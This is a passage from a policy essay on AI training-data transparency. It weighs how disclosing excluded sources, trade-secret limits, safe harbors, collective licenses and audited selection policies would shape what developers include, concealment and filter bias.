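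*b* + *e* > *p* × *q* × *L*.

In the earlier example, the source was worth $2 million and disclosure raised the expected loss from using it to $5 million. The developer would keep the source if having to report that it was excluded would cost more than $3 million.

Reporting what a corpus leaves out could plausibly push developers to include a neglected language. If a developer reported that its corpus contained almost no Norwegian, Norwegian agencies might buy a different model, and a competitor could advertise its better coverage. The European Commission also lists linguistic and cultural diversity among the interests that the summaries should serve. A developer would probably lose less by omitting a suppressed political history, whose readers may be a few thousand exiles and scholars. It might even benefit from reporting that it excluded hate speech, because many customers would praise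 the decision. Reporting exclusions would therefore help most when the missing material has organized or paying supporters.

Readers also need something to compare a developer's disclosure with. If a company writes only "we removed low-quality text," they can't tell whether its filters removed some kinds of text more than others. Publishing the share of documents in each language and subject that passed the filters would be more informative. In the C4 audit, about 58 percent of pages in African American English passed the word-list filter, compared with 94 percent in White-aligned English. A developer that published the ratio of those two rates, 0.62, could alert readers to a problem without naming any websites.

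Developers could calculate such figures with fairly little work by sorting a random sample of documents by language and subject before filtering, then counting how many the filters kept in each group. They should not have to publish complete blocklists, since a list of sites removed for abuse images or piracy would help people find those sites.

#### Demands for more exclusions

Reporting exclusions could also make a corpus narrower. If a company announced that it had removed racist forums, campaigners could ask why it had kept a particular religious or political site. If several companies reported removing the same kind of material, others might copy them to look responsible. In the school library cases, officials and activists worked from lists of suspect titles, and campaigners could use a published list of excluded subjects the same way.

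Developers might also exaggerate in their disclosures. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* reports that after American companies were required to disclose sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little. An AI company that feared criticism could similarly claim to filter every kind of offensive text. Users would then believe the model lacked material it had learned from.

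Changing the wording of the disclosure question could reduce both problems. Asking developers what harmful content they removed rewards a long answer. The question could instead be how much lawful text their filters removed and why, which presents removal as something to justify. Figures for all subjects, including cooking and sport, would also give campaigners a less convenient target than a list of controversial categories. These are reasonable expectations about incentives, but no disclosure law has tested them on AI developers.

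### Trade secrets

Developers object that detailed disclosure would help their competitors. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that regulators should protect trade secrets "at all costs". Open Future replied that EU law does not go that far. Information counts as a trade secret only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A dataset that anyone can download is therefore not a trade secret. Even when information does qualify, the law can require its disclosure in the public interest.

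Matulionyte adds that avoiding lawsuits or embarrassment is not the kind of value that trade secret law protects. On this view, a company that hid its use of a shadow library only because authors would sue could not claim that use as a trade secret. But the motives are hard to separate, because if the library also made the model better than its rivals, the company could argue that secrecy had commercial value.

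The developers' objection that disclosure helps competitors is strongest for filters and data mixtures. A competitor could save money by copying mixture proportions that took many small training runs to find, as Olmo 3's did. Exact filter thresholds and classifier code would be similarly useful. The share of Norwegian documents that passed a filter would help a competitor much less, which is another reason to prefer disclosing such figures to disclosing a technical description of the filter.

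### Reducing the liability

Buick argues that disclosure only helps people enforce existing copyright law. A broad exception for text and data mining can therefore remove much of the pressure that disclosure adds. The EU's exception does this for much of the web, but not for shadow libraries or websites that have opted out. Buick expects individual authors to gain little from the AI Act's summaries because the opt-out has serious flaws.

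Collective licenses could help where an exception doesn't apply. An organization representing many authors grants permission for all their works, so a developer doesn't have to negotiate book by book. Nordic countries use extended collective licenses, which also cover authors who never joined the organization, unless they opt out. Norway's National Library uses one to let people in Norway read copyrighted books online. A similar license for AI training could cover out-of-print histories whose copyright owners nobody can find.

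Such a license would also reduce exposure under the EU template, which requires little detail about licensed data. It would not help with anonymous forum posts or leaked documents. A small nonprofit would need a lower price than a large company, or the license would shift the losses from rich developers to poor ones.

A safe harbor would instead limit a developer's liability in return for honest disclosure. American copyright law already protects online services from damages over their users' uploads if they follow certain rules, such as removing infringing material after a complaint. Lin and colleagues propose a similar "AI harbour". Data suppliers would have to disclose where their data came from, and developers would have to curate the data and limit how much their models memorize. A new division of the US Copyright Office would certify and audit companies.

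In the earlier example, suppose a safe harbor reduced the possible loss from $100 million to $15 million, but only for developers that disclosed the source. The expected loss from open use would fall to 0.5 × 0.1 × $15 million, or $750,000. Open use would be worth $1.25 million to the developer, compared with $500,000 for a license, $250,000 for concealment and nothing for exclusion. The developer would have no reason to conceal or exclude the source, but also none to pay for a license.

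Rights holders can fairly object to that result. They can also object that a safe harbor for past conduct would reward companies that copied works without permission and disclosed it later, while companies that had paid for licenses would get nothing. A safe harbor that covered Anthropic's downloads could have left the authors with far less than their settlement.

Requiring payment would answer part of the objection. If the developer in the example had to pay $800,000 into a fund for authors to qualify for the safe harbor, open use would be worth $450,000. The developer would then buy a license where one was available and use the safe harbor where none was. Limiting the protection to future training would avoid rewarding old piracy, but lawmakers wouldn't get full disclosure of past copying, because companies would still face full damages for it and have a strong reason to keep hiding it.

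Recent American proposals mostly punish concealment instead. IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would require developers to report the copyrighted works they trained on and let owners sue those who failed to. In the earlier model, if the penalty for concealment rises and liability does not fall, developers license what they can and exclude the rest.

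### A selection policy for training data

Developers could adopt written selection policies like those that help librarians resist pressure. A policy would specify who may remove a source and list the acceptable reasons, such as illegality, privacy, an owner's opt-out, danger or poor quality. It would also state that expected criticism is not a sufficient reason to exclude lawful and useful text. An engineer who wanted to keep a contested archive could then cite a company rule instead of defending it alone.

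Such a policy could easily become a public relations document. Almost anything can be labeled "poor quality", and staff can avoid controversial material through routine procedures, as Fiske's librarians did. To prevent this, the company would have to record the reason for each removal when it made the decision, and let an outside auditor read the records. Publishing the policy would give it some legal force in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception, as it has with privacy policies.

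The auditor could also test the filters directly, which would show how they treat controversial material without revealing anything about the company's sources. It could run 1,000 lawful documents on contested subjects through the filters, along with 1,000 documents of similar length, language and style on uncontroversial subjects. If 700 of the uncontroversial documents passed but only 400 of the contested ones did, the company would have to explain the difference. The auditor would need to keep the documents secret and replace them regularly so that the company could not adjust its filters to pass the test.

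A policy that only handles complaints about sources would not help an archive that the company never collected, just as library complaint procedures do little for a book that nobody ordered. The policy could also let people nominate sources and require the company to answer in writing. The keepers of an archive of massacre survivors' testimony could then ask for it to be included, and if the company refused, its reasons would be on record.
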